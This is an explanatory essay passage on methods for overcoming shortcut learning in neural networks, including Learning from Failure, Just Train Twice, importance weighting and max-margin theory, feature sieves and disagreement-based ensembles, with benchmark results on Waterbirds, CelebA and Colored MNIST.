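Whitening acts on features a network has already learned. It can therefore correct a last layer that gives the core feature too little weight, but it can't add a core feature that the hidden layers never learned. A logit penalty applied throughout training could in principle do both. The published accuracy figures don't show whether it does, because correcting the last layer alone would also raise them.

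## Can other changes to training prevent it?

Logit penalties limit a network's confidence, which preserves some of the error the network needs in order to learn a second feature. Training can also restore that error by giving more weight to examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label, or by erasing the shortcut from the network. Another approach trains several models and penalises agreement between them.

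### Learning from a first network's mistakes

If a shortcut is right on 99% of training examples, a network can learn that the core feature is more reliable from only the other 1%. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, find such exceptions without knowing what the shortcut is. They use a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits, where the digit always determines the label and each digit usually has its own colour. When 99% of training images had their digit's usual colour, an ordinary network scored 50.3% on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits. A network trained on images with unrelated colours scored 96.4%. When the task was to name the colour instead, the misleading digits barely reduced accuracy, which was 99.97%.

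During training on the digits, the loss on the exceptions first rose. It began to fall only once the loss on the other images was close to zero. Nam and colleagues therefore train two networks side by side. The first uses a loss whose gradient is the usual one multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability given to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. An example that the network gets badly wrong has a small p and hardly affects it, so the network keeps following the shortcut. The second network uses cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

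first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss).

Suppose the first network has a margin of 4.6 on the 99 ordinary examples and -4.6 on the exception, while the second has learned nothing yet. The first network's loss is 0.01 on each ordinary example and 4.61 on the exception, and the second network's loss is 0.69 on every example. Each ordinary example gets a weight of 0.014 and the exception gets 0.87, which is 38% of the total weight. At the start of training, this weighting reduces the net push towards the shortcut from 98% to 24% of the push towards a core feature of the same size.

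With colours that matched in 99.5% of training images, this method raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. The first network has to rely almost entirely on colour for the method to work well. With 99% matching colours, the method reached 74.0%, but it reached only 49.9% when the first network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which lets that network also learn part of the digit's shape.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler procedure in *Just Train Twice*. They train an ordinary network for a limited time, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a new network on data that repeats those examples many times. The table shows their worst-group accuracies. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, needs a group label for every training example.

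| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Some of the improvement has little to do with shortcuts. On CelebA, the first network's mistakes included 94.7% of the blond men, but blond men made up only 9.4% of the mistakes. By the published figures, about three quarters of the mistakes were blond women, whose hair colour agrees with the shortcut. Repeating these images mainly corrects for the rarity of blond hair. On Waterbirds, leaving waterbirds on water out of the repeated set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments.

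The improvement also depends on the baseline and on how researchers choose the settings. Puli and colleagues reran Just Train Twice and ordinary training, using group labels to choose the settings for both. Just Train Twice scored 75.2% on CelebA, compared with 72.8% for ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its score fell to 40.6% on CelebA and 62.5% on Waterbirds.

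The first network can also get an example wrong because the label is wrong. If 1% of examples contradict the shortcut and another 1% are mislabeled, both methods may give the two groups about the same extra weight. This could matter on CelebA, where the labels for blond hair are unreliable.

### When there are no mistakes to learn from

If the shortcut is right on every training example, the minority group is empty, so reweighting it has no effect. Just Train Twice would then repeat examples that the first network misclassified for other reasons. Nam and colleagues state that their method assumes some examples contradict the shortcut.

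Their results on real photographs complicate this. They built a dataset called Biased Action Recognition (BAR), in which each of six actions appears in its typical place during training, such as climbing on a rock wall, and in other places during testing. Their method raised test accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%, although the training set has no deliberate exceptions. One possible reason is that the typical place is harder to recognise in some photographs than in others. The first network would do worse on those photographs, so they would get more weight. A shortcut can vary in strength even if it is never wrong, and the logit penalty relies on the same kind of variation.

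### Why the weights can stop mattering

Extra weight on an example may have no lasting effect if a model trains until its loss is almost zero. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why for linear models in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. Training approaches the max-margin solution, which depends on where the examples are and not on how many copies there are, so the extra weight doesn't change it.

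The shape of cross-entropy explains why the weights fade. At large margins the loss is close to exp(-margin), and

256 × exp(-margin) = exp(-(margin - 5.5)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by 5.5. That is a large change when margins are around 5 but a small one when they are around 500.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The class weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images classified as dogs. Weight decay restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same difference.

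*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to example weights that change during training, as in group DRO. The proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more inputs than examples. Each step adds some multiple of each training input to the model's weights. If the training inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them fits every label exactly. The example weights affect how training reaches that combination but cannot change it.

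They prove a similar result for very wide networks. Weight decay makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Sagawa and colleagues had found this pattern in their experiments with group DRO, which raises a group's weight whenever its loss is high. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Settings | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO |
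|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, long training | 41.1% | 41.1% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted nearly every training image, so the worst group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had nothing left to correct. With strong weight decay, the networks could no longer fit every image. On CelebA, ordinary training then misclassified most of the blond men in the training set, while group DRO kept its worst-group training accuracy at 93.4%. Group DRO's average test accuracy was about two points lower than ordinary training's.

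The Waterbirds result with standard settings fits the theory less neatly. Group DRO classified every training image correctly and still beat ordinary training by 17 points. The theorems describe what happens in the limit of unlimited training, and real training can stop well before a network approaches that limit.

This matters because starvation is mostly a delay when some examples contradict the shortcut. In the linear example with features of sizes 3 and 1, the shortcut was wrong in one of every hundred examples, and the core feature overtook it at about time 150. If the exception has a weight of 99, the pushes on the shortcut cancel from the start, and the model uses only the core feature throughout. It reaches the same end point without the delay. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) likewise finds that weights affect the speed of convergence on separable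 data.

Weighting helps less when the max-margin solution combines the shortcut with memorised noise. Puli and colleagues point out that a weighted model still approaches that solution, whereas discarding majority examples changes it. But discarding examples also leaves a smaller dataset, which is easier to memorise.

Wang and colleagues instead change the loss so that it falls more slowly at large margins. If the loss is 1/margin, the push from an example is its weight divided by the square of its margin. An example with a weight of 256 then pushes harder than an unweighted one until its margin is 16 times as large. That ratio stays at 16 however large the margins grow. In their experiments with neural networks, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy.

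### Erasing the feature that won

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, try to remove the easy feature from the network so that the error returns. Their method needs no counterexamples. It attaches a small auxiliary network to one of the middle layers and alternates between two steps:

- **Identify.** The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from what the middle layer already contains. Its errors don't affect the main network, which trains as usual.
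- **Erase.** At regular intervals, training freezes the auxiliary network and changes the layers below it until its prediction is as close as possible to an even split between the classes.

If the early layers no longer carry the easy feature, the later layers can't use it to fit the labels. The network's errors rise, and training on those errors can lead it to learn other features. Placing the auxiliary network earlier or later, or giving it more layers, changes which features it can find and erase.

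The sieve worked well on a two-class Colored MNIST in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. On test images with randomised colour, it raised accuracy from 57.0% with ordinary training to 99.5%. It worked much less well on pictures that pair a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Accuracy with randomised digits rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%, although Shah and colleagues had shown that a network can learn similar photographs well without the digits. The sieve did stop the network from using the digit, since accuracy with randomised photographs fell from 100% to 48.9%, so suppressing one feature evidently doesn't guarantee that the network learns the other well.

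On BAR, with settings chosen using only images like those in training, the sieve scored 65.8%, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training. This gap probably overstates the benefit of erasing, and the starting weights may explain much of it. Tiwari and Shenoy started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but they appear to have taken some baselines from earlier papers. Their other figure for ordinary training on BAR, 51.9%, is identical to the one Nam and colleagues reported. In the same comparison, ordinary training after self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, scored 60.9%.

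### Training models to disagree

Separately trained networks tend to learn the same easy feature, so an ordinary ensemble doesn't help. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, add a penalty for similarity between the models. For each training example, they compute how each model's top score would change if its input changed slightly. The penalty grows when two models' scores respond to the same changes.

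The linear example shows how this penalty can separate two features that always agree. A model that gives every example a margin of 1 normally has a weight of 0.3 on the strong feature and 0.1 on the weak one. Two such models have an overlap of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If one model instead uses only the strong feature, with a weight of 1/3, and the other uses only the weak feature, with a weight of 1, both still have a margin of 1 but their overlap is zero. The penalty thus gives the weak feature a learning signal that doesn't disappear when the models fit the labels. It doesn't guarantee this split, however, because the models can also reduce their overlap by giving the same feature weights with opposite signs.

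Teney and colleagues tested the idea on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. Any one of the four was enough to predict the label. In each of several experiments, they trained 32 ordinary models with various common forms of regularisation, and every model relied on the handwritten digit alone. None did better than chance when only one of the other images was informative. The collections trained with the penalty included models that had learned images ordinary training ignored.

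Disagreement between classifiers is more useful on images where the features predict different labels. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of training images in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds give the same answers on all of these images. Photographs from a new setting may include cows in the desert, where the classifiers disagree, and this disagreement can be detected without labelling the photographs.

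DivDis trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training images. On unlabelled images, training also reduces the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. Rewarding different answers would not be enough, because two heads could both rely on the background and still give opposite answers on every unlabelled image.

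Suppose the two animals are equally common and the background matches the animal in half of the unlabelled images. An animal head and a background head have a mutual information of 0, the lowest possible value. Two background heads have a mutual information of 0.69, whether they always agree or always disagree. But if the background matches the animal in 99% of the unlabelled images, even an animal head and a background head have a mutual information of about 0.64. The penalty would then push the heads away from the two features the researchers want, so the unlabelled images should come from a setting where the shortcut often fails.

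To choose a head, Lee and colleagues get correct labels for the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, usually 16 images. In some experiments, a single label was enough. In tests where the shortcut always predicted the correct label in training, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting beat two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains its models one after another. The first can be an ordinary network. The second is trained on the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on images from outside the training distribution. Either approach can still miss the core feature if the data contain more shortcuts than there are models, since two models can disagree by using two different shortcuts.

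### Learning rate and weight decay

Changing only the learning rate and weight decay can make a large difference. In experiments by Puli and colleagues, it moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points. They suggest that a high learning rate combined with strong weight decay makes training unstable enough to keep the margins from growing, much as a logit penalty does.

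The loss curves fit this explanation. If every example had the same margin, the best model's loss of about 0.4 on both groups would mean a margin of about 0.7 and an error of 0.33. That is two thirds of the error at the start of training, so the network had kept most of its learning signal. But Puli and colleagues show curves for only two combinations of settings, which also differ in other ways that could matter.

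Strong weight decay alone isn't a reliable remedy. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on both datasets. If both features are always right, as in the linear example, neither the learning rate nor weight decay changes the 9-to-1 split. Changing the optimiser didn't help with the crescents or in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of example weights fades under Adam too.

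### What the training data cannot decide

If a core feature and a shortcut both fit every training label, the training data can't identify which one is the shortcut. Suppose one person labels pictures of cows on grass and camels in the desert by animal, and another labels them by background. Their training labels are identical, so any method produces the same model for both. But they want opposite answers for a cow in the desert, so the model's accuracy on such pictures, averaged over the two people, is 50%.

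A method can still favour complex features, which helps when the core feature is complex but does harm when it is simple. Tiwari and Shenoy demonstrate this dependence with their sieve. They used the same Colored MNIST training set twice, choosing the settings once with validation images in which only shape was informative and once with images in which only colour was. The first network relied on shape and the second on colour.

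Researchers need information from outside the original training set to tell which features the model should use. This could be a few labelled images from the new setting, training data from several sources, or a person's judgment after looking at which parts of an image the model uses. Teney and colleagues argue that researchers can supply this information after training, when they choose among finished models. A small amount can be enough. Just Train Twice kept its worst-group accuracy when Liu and colleagues cut the group-labelled validation sets to 119 images for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA.

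But choosing among models works only if at least one of them has learned the core feature. All the ordinary models trained on Teney's collages relied on the handwritten digit, so no one could have selected one that recognised the clothing, even with unlimited labelled images.
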